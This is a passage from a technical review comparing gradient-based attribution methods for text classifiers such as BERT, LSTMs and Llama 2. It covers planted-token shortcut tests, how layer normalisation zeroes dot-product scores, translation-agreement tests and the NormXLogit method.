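- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if the text also contains another special token.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first gives the label.

The researchers applied each rule to three two-class datasets. SST2 contains film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, IMDB contains reviews about ten times as long, and the third dataset contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. To make a synthetic example, they sampled a text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule, regardless of the text's meaning. A glowing review could therefore become a negative example. The synthetic examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts and kept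 the original label, so that neither token by itself was enough to identify the label.

They then trained one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data, and tested both on texts that all contained the shortcut. Every classifier trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, which shows that it applies the rule consistently. Those trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts predicts the label. On ordinary test data, the planted rules reduced accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

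Two measures compare a ranking with the planted tokens. Precision at *k* is the share of the planted tokens that appear among the *k* highest-scoring tokens, where *k* is the number of tokens in the rule. With *P*(*x*) for the planted tokens in text *x*, *T*(*x*) for the top *k* tokens and *D* for the test set,

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|T(x) \cap P(x)|}{k}.$$

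Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a score ranks one token of an ordered pair 1st and the other 40th, its precision at 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 40. A perfect score has a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

### The same scores on two architectures

The table gives precision at *k* for scores computed from gradients of the logit. The LSTM norm columns use L2, though L1 gave nearly the same figures. On BERT, L1 and L2 agreed to two decimal places.

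| Dataset and rule | BERT, L1 or L2 norm | BERT, dot product | BERT, signed mean | LSTM, L2 norm | LSTM, dot product | LSTM, signed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | .99 | .29 | .41 | .95 | 1.00 | .28 |
| SST2, token in context | .99 | .58 | .44 | .50 | .76 | .23 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 1.00 | .31 | .42 | .51 | .92 | .28 |
| IMDB, single token | .99 | .59 | .41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .25 |
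| IMDB, token in context | .87 | .35 | .38 | .50 | .35 | .27 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | .96 | .50 | .41 | .52 | .81 | .20 |
| Toxicity, single token | .99 | .41 | .41 | .37 | 1.00 | .59 |
| Toxicity, token in context | .99 | .43 | .45 | .54 | .68 | .48 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | .47 | .44 | .56 | .88 | .60 |

On BERT, the norms scored .99 or more on seven of the nine sets, and their lowest score was .87, on the long IMDB reviews. The dot product never scored above .59. Using the gradient of the probability instead of the logit left these figures unchanged and moved the signed mean only slightly, to between .34 and .46.

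The dot product did not beat the norms on every LSTM test. The norms found single planted tokens in film reviews as well as the dot product did, or nearly so, but fell behind on the two-token rules, where a precision of about .5 means that they found one of the two tokens on average. The dot product did much worse than the norm for a token in context on IMDB, with a precision of .35 and a mean rank of 212, against .50 and 22. A method that finds single tokens perfectly can therefore miss a slightly more complicated rule in the same model.

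Signed scores can also succeed on BERT. LIME, whose scores are signed, found 98% of the single tokens on SST2 and 99% on IMDB, but only 59% for a token in context on the toxicity data. It needed up to 3,000 altered copies of each text and still did worse than the gradient norms, which need one backward pass.

### Near the top or near the bottom

The dot product's precision on BERT is poor but far better than chance, since a random ranking would put a single planted token first at most 6% of the time. Yet on most sets the dot product's mean rank is no better than a random ranking's, because when it doesn't put the planted token first, it places it lower on average than a random ranking would.

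On SST2 with a single token, the precision is .29 and the mean rank 17. The token ranks first in 29% of texts, so its average rank in the other 71% must be about (17 − .29) / .71, or 24. Random ranking had a mean rank of 11 in the LSTM version of these texts, which implies about 21 tokens per text. BERT's versions are slightly longer because it splits rare words. The planted token was therefore usually at or near the bottom. The same calculation for IMDB gives an average rank of 257 when the token isn't first, in reviews of roughly 240 tokens. For the toxicity comments it gives 55, but their lengths vary too much to tell how close that is to the bottom.

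The dot product apparently gave the planted token a score that was large in magnitude but unreliable in sign. This is close to the idealised case of random signs, which would also explain BERT's results in the 2020 comparison. Ranking by absolute value should then recover many of the misses, although Bastings and colleagues didn't try it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* did, in a masking test on ordinary IMDB reviews. The signed dot product scored −3.2, its absolute value 12.9, and both gradient norms 24.9 (higher is better). Taking the absolute value helped a great deal, but the sign doesn't explain the remaining gap to the norms.

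### Residual connections

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the norms work better on BERT because BERT has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and give the gradient a direct path back to the embeddings. They expect this gradient to be less noisy than an LSTM's. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by training a model without these connections.

Residual connections would also explain only half of the reversal. On BERT, the norm and the dot product are computed from the same gradient vector. If residual connections make this vector cleaner, the dot product should benefit too, but it did much worse on BERT than on the LSTM. Some other feature of BERT must affect the dot product in particular.

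### Layer normalisation and the dot product

A likely explanation is the operation that BERT applies to its embeddings before any other layer. Bastings and colleagues don't propose this explanation. It is derived from BERT's design, not from experiments, although other researchers have proved the central step of the derivation.

For each token *i*, BERT adds three vectors: the word's embedding $w_i$, an embedding of its position in the text, and one that marks which of two texts it belongs to. The sum is $h_i$. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the *d* entries of $h_i$ and divides by their standard deviation:

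$$y_{ij} = \frac{h_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift for each dimension follow, which don't affect the argument. Everything later in the network depends on $h_i$ only through $y_i$.

Adding the same number to every entry of $h_i$ raises the mean by that number, so $y_i$ stays the same. Multiplying $h_i$ by a positive number multiplies the deviations and the standard deviation equally, so $y_i$ stays the same again, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. The output *f* therefore has zero slope in both directions. With $g_i$ for the gradient at $h_i$, the chain rule gives

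$$\sum_j g_{ij} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j g_{ij}\,h_{ij} = 0.$$

The signed mean and the dot product with $h_i$ are zero for every token in every text, however much the token matters. The norms are not affected, because they sum non-negative values, which can't cancel.

Suppose a token has *d* = 3 and $h$ = (3, 1, −1). The entries of $h$ have mean 1 and standard deviation 1.63, so normalizing them gives $y$ = (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the logit is the first entry of $y$ plus twice the second, it equals 1.22, and its gradient at $h$ is (−0.31, 0.61, −0.31). The gradient's entries sum to zero, and so do their products with the entries of $h$, which are −0.92, 0.61 and 0.31. The token's dot-product score is therefore zero, although the token is the only source of the logit. The L2 norm of the gradient is 0.75.

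*Observable Propagation* (2023) shows the same thing geometrically by deriving a closed form for the gradient through a layer normalisation. The formula contains one projection that removes the component all dimensions share and another that removes the component along the centred input, so the result is at right angles to both.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the corresponding result for gradient times input. They compared the total score before and after a layer normalisation and found that

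$$\text{total at the input} = \left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\epsilon + \sigma^2}\right) \times \text{total at the output}.$$

With a small $\epsilon$, the factor in brackets is close to zero. They describe the normalisation as running over the tokens of a text, which would make only the total over all tokens vanish. BERT normalises over the dimensions of a single token, so each token's own dot product vanishes. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove for a single vector that the derivative of layer normalisation multiplied by its input tends to zero as $\epsilon$ does.

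### Which vector is the embedding?

Whether the dot product is exactly zero depends on where a researcher takes the gradient. The gradient at the word embedding $w_i$ is the same as at $h_i$, because raising an entry of $w_i$ raises the same entry of the sum by the same amount, so the signed mean is still zero. The dot product with $w_i$ alone generally isn't zero. It equals minus the dot product with the position and segment embeddings, because the dot product with the whole sum is zero. In the example, if the word embedding is (1, 1, 0) and the other two embeddings sum to (2, 0, −1), the word's score is 0.31 and the combined score of the other two is −0.31.

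That score is a poor guide to the word's contribution. If one sets the word embedding to zero, the normalisation stretches the remaining vector back to its usual length, and the logit falls from 1.22 to 0.80. This is a drop of 0.42, while the estimate was 0.31. The estimate has the right sign here, but its size and sign depend on the gradient's direction relative to the position embedding, which has nothing to do with the word's meaning. With the gradient taken after the normalisation instead, neither sum has to be zero.

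Bastings and colleagues don't say at which of these points they took the gradient, but their integrated gradients results give a strong hint. On BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision to two decimals as the dot product on all nine sets, whether computed with 100 or 1,000 steps and from logits or probabilities. On the LSTM, the two methods often differed. For the token-in-context shortcut in the toxicity data, integrated gradients had a precision of .95 and the dot product .68.

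This agreement is what scaling would produce. If the path shrinks the whole of $h_i$ for all tokens together, the output stays constant along the way, and the gradient at a fraction *k*/*m* of the distance is *m*/*k* times the gradient at the end. Averaging over *m* steps gives

$$\text{integrated gradients score} = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}\right) \times \text{dot-product score}.$$

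The factor is 5.2 for 100 steps and 7.5 for 1,000. It is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the ranking. Starting from the logit or the probability also makes no difference, since both are constant on this path. The experiment probably scaled the summed embeddings, because shrinking only the word embeddings would change their proportion to the position embeddings, and the methods would no longer match.

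In that case a dot product with the full sum is zero in theory, so a ranking based on it would reflect only the constant $\epsilon$ and rounding errors. The paper describes multiplying by the word embedding, which would give the arbitrary score from the example, and neither score measures what the word contributes.

Results with a different baseline support this account. When Bastings and colleagues replaced the zeros with the embedding of BERT's mask token, the path no longer ran through the origin, and the precision of integrated gradients on the logit rose from .59 to .99 for single tokens on IMDB and from .29 to .71 on SST2. Both versions used the same signed sum to reduce the gradients to one score per token, so adding signed numbers can't be the whole problem. With the mask baseline, integrated gradients still found only about half of the planted tokens for the two-token rules on the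 toxicity data.

The signed-mean results are also consistent with the derivation. When a sum should be exactly zero, the computed value is a small rounding error, which tends to be larger when the numbers being summed are larger. A planted token with the largest gradient would then often get the largest error, but with an arbitrary sign, so it would rank first about half the time. Measured precision on BERT is between .34 and .46 on every dataset, an oddly narrow range for texts as different as one-line reviews and long comments. On the LSTM, where nothing forces the sum to zero, precision ranges from .20 to .60.

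### A repaired dot product

Ali and colleagues propose treating the standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass, which should fix the problem if dividing by the standard deviation causes it. In the example, the gradient becomes (0, 0.61, −0.61), and its dot product with (3, 1, −1) is 1.22, the token's full contribution to the logit.

The test of this change starts with a text made only of unknown-word tokens and restores the real tokens in order of score, highest first. The measure is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. On SST-2 sentences, random order scored .664, the plain dot product .847, and the dot product with a constant standard deviation .907. Treating the attention weights as constants as well raised this only to .908. On IMDB the corresponding figures were .673, .920, .935 and .939.

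The plain dot product did far better than random here, so it cannot have been zero or noise. Ali and colleagues took only the embeddings and tokeniser from a pre-trained BERT, and their SST-2 classifier reached 81.3% accuracy, against 93.1% for the BERT that Bastings and colleagues fine-tuned. They describe the input features as the embeddings with positions already added, so these vectors may already have passed the first normalisation. The experiment shows that layer normalisation damages the dot product and that a small change repairs much of the damage. The researchers compared no norms, so it is unknown from this experiment whether the repaired score would beat a gradient norm.

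A second test in the same study ignored the sign of the scores. It removed tokens from lowest to highest absolute score and measured how far the logits moved, so lower is better. On SST-2, the plain dot product scored 2.10, the repaired one 1.78, and the repaired one with constant attention weights 1.56, against 3.97 for random order. This agrees with the planted-token results, where the size of the dot product was informative.

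### Decoders that normalise elsewhere

In GPT-2 and most later decoders, the models that generate text from left to right, each block computes an update from a normalised copy of the token's vector and adds it to the unnormalised original. These models don't normalise the embedding before everything else, so both parts of the derivation need checking again.

In GPT-2 the signed mean is still zero. Adding a constant to every entry of an embedding doesn't change the output, because every layer that reads the vector subtracts the mean first, including the final normalisation. Llama models use a variant of this normalisation that divides by the root mean square and doesn't subtract the mean, so the signed mean can take any value.

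The dot product is no longer forced to zero in either kind of decoder. Doubling the embedding leaves the first block's normalised input unchanged, so the block's update stays about the same size while the vector it is added to doubles. Later layers then receive a different mixture of the two, and the output changes. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) identifies the same cause in models trained on a task about three-dimensional shapes. A stack of normalisation and attention layers easily became insensitive to the scale of its input, but residual connections kept full transformers somewhat sensitive to it. The transformers reduced this sensitivity by making the attention outputs longer than the vectors they were added to. A language model that did the same in its early layers would have small, if not exactly zero, dot products for the same reason as BERT.

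Evidence on this order of normalisation comes mainly from images. Mehri and colleagues tested vision transformers, which normalise inside each block as GPT-2 does, by removing the highest-scoring parts of each image first. Averaged over four image collections, random scores reached 26.9 and gradient times input reached 37.0. Correcting gradient times input for normalisation, attention and activation functions raised it only to 38.1, and on a collection of X-rays the corrected version did worse (21.6 against 25.5). The corrections helped much more when the researchers summed scores across all layers, raising the average from 48.1 to 62.8. The BERT results, in which the dot product failed and the norm succeeded, may therefore not hold for decoders.

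### The 12 to 13% result

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a simpler version of the planted-token study before it appeared. They added the word "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones, in 30% of the SST training examples, and measured how often the planted word scored highest. It did so in 12.1% of cases with the gradient and 13.5% with integrated gradients. Bastings and colleagues blame these low figures on the signed mean.

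In the appendix of the earlier study, Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that they preferred the average to the L2 norm because its sign shows whether a token counts for or against a prediction. This reasoning fails on BERT if layer normalisation works as derived above. They differentiated with respect to the token embedding, and the average of that gradient would then be zero, with no meaningful sign.

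The average probably doesn't account for the whole failure. With the same reduction, Bastings and colleagues found 41% to 43% of single planted tokens on SST2 with BERT, more than three times as many. In the experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, "dragon" appeared only in reviews that were already positive, so a model could label every training example correctly from ordinary sentiment words without learning the planted ones. They report 90.3% accuracy for the classifier but no test of whether it relied on "dragon" or "lizard". Bastings and colleagues made the planted token set the label regardless of the review, so the model had to use it.

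The averaged gradient performed better in a test on real data that did check the model's reliance on the shortcut, a numerical rating in the text of IMDB reviews. Changing the rating to 1 for positive reviews and 10 for negative ones flipped 38% of the predictions. The averaged gradient put a rating among its five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of the reviews, and integrated gradients did so in 78%.

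### How far the BERT result reaches

The planted tokens always support the label that the model predicts. This test therefore does not penalize a score for lacking a sign, but it does penalize a signed score whenever the sign is wrong. The mixed documents of 2018 favored signed scores instead, because they contained evidence against the predicted class. Bastings and colleagues ran one variation that could have revealed the norm's lack of a sign as a weakness. They built test sets in which the planted rule always contradicted the original label, so that the rest of the review supported the other class, and the results were very similar. But the models labelled nearly every planted text correctly, so they had presumably learned to ignore the review when a shortcut was present, and the opposing words would have had small gradients.

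A classifier that bases its decision on one or two tokens is also an easy case, because the norm only has to pick out where the output is most sensitive. An ordinary review is harder because the evidence is spread over many words, which must be ranked correctly.

The results come from a single training run per model on English tasks with two classes. The paper's recommendation is correspondingly narrow, advising the L2 norm when a developer works with BERT and wants to know whether a simple combination of tokens could decide the label.

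Layer normalisation raises a further doubt about the norm's near-perfect score. *Observable Propagation* reports that the gradient through a normalisation is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the input vector. In the three-dimensional example, doubling $h$ to (6, 2, −2) leaves the logit at 1.22 and halves the gradient's L2 norm from 0.75 to 0.37. A token with a short embedding therefore gets a larger norm than an equally important token with a long one. Tokens that a researcher adds to a pre-trained vocabulary could well have embeddings of unusual length, and Bastings and colleagues don't report the lengths. They also didn't test the norm of the product of gradient and embedding, which avoids this effect because doubling the embedding cancels the halving of the gradient.

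*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* is somewhat reassuring because it applies the same norm to ordinary tokens, though it shares two authors with the planted-token study. The method keeps the five highest-scoring tokens of each text and groups texts whose top tokens are similar. On a version of SST2 with a planted two-token rule, one group contained all 227 planted texts and no others.

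In a sample of 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled negative, one group had the top tokens "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". About 98% of the reviews in that group contained a numerical rating, and the group held half of the sample's 245 reviews with ratings. Groups based on average embeddings or on word statistics reached at most 16%. The digits and slash come from BERT's own vocabulary, so unusual embeddings are unlikely to explain their high rank. The method found nothing in about half of the reviews with ratings, mostly because at most one digit was among the top five tokens. BERT may not have relied on the rating in those reviews, or it may have done so without the norm showing it.

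*DBR* (2025), a method for training language models to depend less on shortcuts, also uses an L2 norm to find them, but applies it to each token's integrated-gradient vector, with zero embeddings as the baseline. Bastings and colleagues tested only the signed sum for integrated gradients, so their results provide little evidence about this combination. Taking a norm avoids the cancellation that affects the sum on BERT. *DBR* then treats the highest-scoring tokens of every text as its shortcuts, although a word can score high whether it is a spurious clue or a legitimate reason for the label.

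## Comparing scores across translations of one sentence, 2022

Planting tokens shows clearly whether a score finds what a classifier relies on, but the test only works on classifiers trained on an artificial rule. Removing words works on any classifier but leaves text unlike the training data. Zaman and Belinkov avoid both problems by comparing scores across translations. A German translation of an English sentence is ordinary text with the same meaning, so a multilingual model should treat the two alike. A faithful score should then rank "train" in the English sentence about as high as "Zug" in the German one. This follows Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that similar inputs call for similar explanations.

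### Aligning the words

The researchers fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, to label English sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, with three training runs each. They scored the words of English test pairs and of their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, languages that both models handle well. An alignment program then matched the words of each translation to the English words. One English word can correspond to several foreign words, so its aligned score is the sum of their scores:

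$$\bar{s}_k = \sum_{j \text{ aligned with } k} s'_j,$$

where $s'_j$ is the score of word *j* in the translation. The scores in this example are invented:

| English word | Score | German counterpart | Score | Aligned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | Der | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| train | 0.5 | Zug | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| leaves | 0.3 | fährt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| at | 0.2 | um | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8pm | 0.9 | 20, Uhr | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7 |

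The test compares the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In this example, "8pm" comes first in both, and the other four words each move by one place. The correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8. A scoring method's final score is its average correlation over all sentence pairs and the four languages.

To check this procedure, Zaman and Belinkov matched the words at random. The correlations fell to nearly zero, so the agreement depends on which words correspond. As a second check, they compared the models' internal vectors for sentences and their translations, which were more reliably similar in multilingual models than in models trained on one language. However, two sentences can have similar vectors overall even if the model relies on different words in each.

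### The same scores under different tests

The table gives results for explanations of the model's top prediction. The first three columns of figures are averages over the multilingual models, and the last gives results from the human-agreement test on e-SNLI with three English BERT models. Comprehensiveness is averaged over removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and sufficiency over keeping only those tokens.

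| Score | Agreement across translations | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, mean | .0588 | .2945 | .2812 | .395 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | .7202 | .3146 | .2479 | .651 |
| Plain gradient, mean of absolute values | .5676 | .3075 | .2588 | .653 |
| Plain gradient, L2 | .5664 | .3158 | .2640 | .653 |
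| Guided backpropagation, mean | .0026 | .2845 | .2739 | .413 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | .1878 | .3043 | .2860 | .473 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | .6095 | .3098 | .2670 | .633 |
| Embedding, mean | .5552 | .2781 | .2551 | .230 |
| Embedding, L2 | .6965 | .3111 | .3209 | .437 |
| LIME | .0421 | .2968 | .2888 | .407 |
| Occlusion | .1480 | .2898 | .2887 | .547 |
| Shapley value sampling | .2283 | .2908 | .2788 | .522 |

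In the translation test, the score for gradient times input depends heavily on the reduction. It is .0588 with the mean, which ranks words as the dot product does, and .7202 with the norm of the product. Integrated gradients show the same pattern. For the plain gradient, the two reductions tie, as they did for human agreement.

Guided backpropagation with the mean, which should again equal the signed mean of the plain gradient, has a correlation of only .0026. This is expected if layer normalisation leaves only rounding errors in the signed mean, since the errors in an English sentence should be unrelated to those in its German translation.

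The two versions of gradient times input score nearly the same on the removal tests. On comprehensiveness, the norm is ahead by .02 on average. This lead comes from mBERT, where the norm scored .3136 and the dot product .2658. On XLM-R, the dot product was slightly ahead, at .3232 against .3155.

### Signed scores and the class being explained

LIME and occlusion, which also give signed scores, did badly in the translation test too. One reason is that the test can compare explanations of two different classes. mBERT labelled 81.5% of the English pairs correctly but only 69.5% of the Bulgarian ones. The translations keep the correct label, so the model's predictions must differ on at least 12% of the pairs. If the model predicts "entailment" for the English pair and "neutral" for the Bulgarian one, a word can support the first label and count against the second. This change of sign can invert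 a signed ranking, but not a ranking by norm, because norms are never negative.

Zaman and Belinkov also explained the loss for the correct label, which gives both languages the same target. The signed scores improved. Integrated gradients with the mean rose from .1878 to .2439, occlusion from .1480 to .2049, and the dot product from .0588 to .0756. The norm of the product barely changed, from .7202 to .7208. A mismatch between classes therefore explains some of the gap, but most of it remains.

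LIME's score probably also reflects noise. The researchers fitted LIME to 50 altered copies of each text, their software's default, while Bastings and colleagues used up to 3,000. With so few copies, a second run on the same English sentence might give different results. Occlusion involves no random sampling, so this kind of noise can't explain its score.

Words without a counterpart may also favour norms. Taken literally, the formula gives such a word an aligned score of 0, which is the bottom of the ranking for a norm but somewhere in the middle for a signed score. An unmatched "the" or "of" probably belongs at the bottom.

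### Does removing words fail to separate the methods?

Zaman and Belinkov argue that removal tests can't properly distinguish attribution methods. Across all the methods, the standard deviation of the scores was .25 in the translation test, but .01 and .02 in two removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They blame the unnatural inputs that removing words creates, which add noise and, in their view, unfairly help methods like occlusion that also remove words.

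The standard deviations alone are weak evidence, because a correlation and a drop in probability are on different scales. The variation between training runs is stronger evidence, since a single method's comprehensiveness often varied by .01 to .03 across a model's three runs, as much as the methods differ from one another. So the removal tests in this experiment do little to show which reduction is better.

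Other removal tests have separated methods clearly. In the 2020 masking test on e-SNLI, the dot product and the norm of the product were 20 points apart on BERT. *ICE* (2026) reports faithfulness figures from 12.0% to 82.7% across models and languages, and concludes that they depend on the combination of model, language, dataset and way of removing words. As a control for its removal test, it also machine-translated 200 English film-review sentences into French and German to separate the effect of language from that of content.

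*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) reports an audit in which two bilingual annotators checked 50 translated examples in each of four languages. Between 86% and 92% of the translations kept the meaning without significant change. Translation errors at this rate would lower the correlations for every method, but they could not produce a gap as wide as that between .06 and .72.

### A score that ignores the prediction

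A large spread between methods is useful only if differences in faithfulness cause it. The two "Embedding" rows in the table are a reason to doubt that they do. These rows come from layer activation, a method that reads off the values at a chosen layer and uses no gradient. Zaman and Belinkov chose the embedding layer, so the L2 version is the length of the word's embedding. They don't specify whether this means the word embedding alone or the output of the whole embedding block, which also includes position.

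In either case, the score is the same for every class and would be the same if the classifier ignored the word. Yet the embedding's length reached .6965 in the translation test, second only to the norm of the product and well ahead of the gradient's norm. On mBERT, the mean of the embedding's components, which has no obvious link to a word's importance, reached .6974 overall and .7521 on the Spanish translations, where the norm of the product scored .7179.

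Stable properties of words can explain this result. If the length of an embedding depends mostly on what kind of word it represents, "the" and "der" will both have short embeddings, "train" and "Zug" will have longer ones, and the two rankings will agree. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, found such a relationship in skip-gram vectors, an older type of embedding that gives each word one fixed vector. They measured how much a word's presence changes which other words are likely to occur nearby. This value was 0.04 for "the" and "in", and above 10 for rare specialist words such as "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, it explained 83% of the variation in squared embedding length.

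That result doesn't necessarily extend to the input embeddings of mBERT. Oyama and colleagues apply their theory to language models, but for the vectors that enter the final layer, where the model chooses a word. It is still reasonable to guess that common function words differ from rarer content words in the input embeddings too, and the translation test needs only a difference that holds across languages.

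Results for the less familiar languages support this reading. When Zaman and Belinkov added Thai, Swahili and Urdu, the average correlation over all methods was between .14 and .27 for these languages, compared with .36 to .41 for the four main ones. They also found that agreement and accuracy rise together across the seven languages (a correlation of .83). This doesn't necessarily mean that the test tracks how well the model understands a language, because the correlation for the embedding's length also fell, from .70 to .21 on mBERT for Thai, and that length doesn't depend on the model's understanding of the sentence. Poorer word alignment or differences in how the model splits words are more likely causes of that drop. In Swahili, the embedding's length agreed across translations better than the norm of the product did on both models.

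Position could produce agreement in the same way, since a translation often keeps roughly the order of the original. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested whether attribution methods prefer certain words or positions when the input gives no information about the label. They fine-tuned BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, on 20-token sequences, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with random labels. The classifiers performed at chance level, but the top-scoring tokens still followed patterns that random noise could not explain, for every combination of model, method and dataset. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. A translation test could count these preferences as faithfulness.

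### Embedding length inside the norm of the product

The norm of the product contains the embedding's length as well. If the large entries of the gradient don't tend to fall on the same dimensions as the large entries of the embedding, then

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (g_{ij}\,e_{ij})^2} \;\approx\; \frac{\lVert g_i\rVert_2\,\lVert e_i\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The score is then roughly the length of the gradient times the length of the embedding. The dot product multiplies these two lengths by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and the sign of that cosine can differ between an English word and its translation.

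The translation test includes each factor separately, so their contributions can be compared:

| Model | Gradient length | Embedding length | Norm of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | .6276 | .6992 | .7067 |
| XLM-R | .5053 | .6938 | .7336 |

Multiplying the gradient's length by the embedding raises agreement by .08 on mBERT and .23 on XLM-R. Including the gradient raises agreement by only .01 and .04 over the embedding's length alone. The embedding's length, which contains no information about the prediction, therefore gives most of the agreement that made gradient times input with L2 the best method. The .7202 is weaker evidence than it appears for the advice to use that method for the most faithful explanations.

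Layer normalisation distorts the gradient norm, and multiplying the gradient by the embedding can cancel that distortion. The norm of the product might therefore be a better measure of what the model uses, and its similarity to the embedding's length in this test might be a coincidence. A useful control would be to repeat the test with the layers above the embeddings randomised, which would remove anything the model had learned about entailment but keep the embedding lengths the same. If the norm of the product still agreed across translations, the agreement could not be a sign of faithfulness. Zaman and Belinkov randomised only the word alignments.

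Agreement with humans is a partial check, because it distinguishes the scores. On e-SNLI, the embedding's length reached only .437, far below both the norm of the product and the gradient norm. The gradient therefore adds something the embedding lacks, at least for plausibility.

### Using embedding length on purpose

Some researchers treat the embedding's length as a useful signal. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025; first version 2024) multiplies it by a score taken from the model's output, so the method needs no gradient.

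A BERT classifier normally makes its prediction from the final vector of one special token at the start of the text. A small classification layer turns this vector into one logit per class. Abbasi and colleagues apply the same layer to the final vector of every other token and read off the logit for the predicted class. They call this logit attribution, or LogAt. The full score for token *i* is

$$\text{NormXLogit}_i = \lVert e_i \rVert_2 \times \text{LogAt}_i.$$

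The score takes its sign from LogAt, and its magnitude scales with the embedding's length. If "superb" has a logit of 1.5 and an embedding of length 2, its score is 3. If "dull" has a logit of −1 and an embedding of the same length, its score is −2.

They justify the first factor with the results of Oyama and colleagues and with the fact that attention builds each new vector as a weighted sum of the token vectors, so longer vectors should contribute more. This argument is incomplete for BERT, which normalises the length of each token's summed embedding before attention begins. A long word embedding can still matter in BERT by outweighing the position embedding in that sum.

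Their gradient baselines are the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all reduced with the L1 norm. "Gradient times input" in their tables is therefore the sum of the absolute products, which can't be negative, rather than the dot product. The next table gives comprehensiveness, averaged over increasing shares of masked tokens (deleted tokens for Llama 2). Higher is better. The tasks are SST-2, MNLI and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question).

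| Score | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | BERT, QNLI | Llama 2, SST-2 | Llama 2, MNLI | Llama 2, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .245 | .361 | .273 | .256 | .421 | .284 |
| Plain gradient, L1 | .331 | .460 | .360 | .216 | .364 | .334 |
| Gradient times input, L1 | .339 | .456 | .364 | .236 | .442 | .353 |
| Integrated gradients, L1 | .367 | .466 | .364 | .220 | .448 | .336 |
| Embedding length | .311 | .393 | .304 | .299 | .420 | .272 |
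| LogAt | .364 | .566 | .394 | .341 | .518 | .378 |
| NormXLogit | .423 | .556 | .402 | .341 | .519 | .363 |

NormXLogit beat every gradient baseline in these six columns. On DeBERTa, a third model, it also beat them on SST-2 and QNLI but did slightly worse than integrated gradients on MNLI (.566 against .571). DecompX, a method designed for BERT that tracks each token's contribution through the layers, did better than NormXLogit on BERT, with .574, .585 and .460.

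Most of NormXLogit's advantage comes from LogAt rather than from the embedding's length. On Llama 2, multiplying by the length made no difference on SST-2 and MNLI and slightly worsened the result on QNLI. It clearly helped BERT on SST-2, where comprehensiveness rose from .364 to .423, and DeBERTa on QNLI, where it rose from .435 to .474. The length alone did better than random order on BERT but worse than every gradient method. On Llama 2, it was no better than random for MNLI and QNLI.

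On Llama 2 with SST-2, all three gradient baselines did worse than random order. Gradients may fail on large decoders, but the L1 reduction could also be the cause, since opposing words also get high unsigned scores. NormXLogit keeps the sign, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the reduction. Llama models don't force the dot product to zero as BERT does, so a signed gradient baseline would have been worth including.

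The results also reverse when the test keeps the top tokens instead of removing them. In this version, a smaller drop in predicted probability is better. For BERT on MNLI, the probability fell by .381 when only NormXLogit's top tokens remained, compared with .362 for random tokens and .221 to .250 for the gradient baselines. Abbasi and colleagues explain that their method finds words that matter in combination with their context, which the test removes. That may be right, but the results support the claim of greater faithfulness on only one of the two measures.

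Embedding length did best on STS-B, where a model rates how similar two sentences are. Methods are scored by how well the ratings still correlate with the correct ones after masking, so lower is better. On DeBERTa, embedding length scored .199, gradient times input .214 and NormXLogit .320. The researchers note that paired sentences in this dataset often begin alike and differ in a rarer word near the end. Rarer words tend to have longer embeddings, so embedding length can find the word that decides the rating without using any information about the model's reasoning. A norm of the product of gradient and input would benefit from the same coincidence, whether or not the gradient was informative.

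### The norm of the product as a yardstick

The hidden effect of embedding length on a score matters more when researchers use that score to judge other methods. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) estimate how much each token contributes to BERT's final vector by following the vectors through attention, residual connections and layer normalisation. To measure faithfulness, they correlate their token rankings with the norm of gradient times input for the correct class, which they chose partly because of the 2020 comparison by Atanasova and colleagues.

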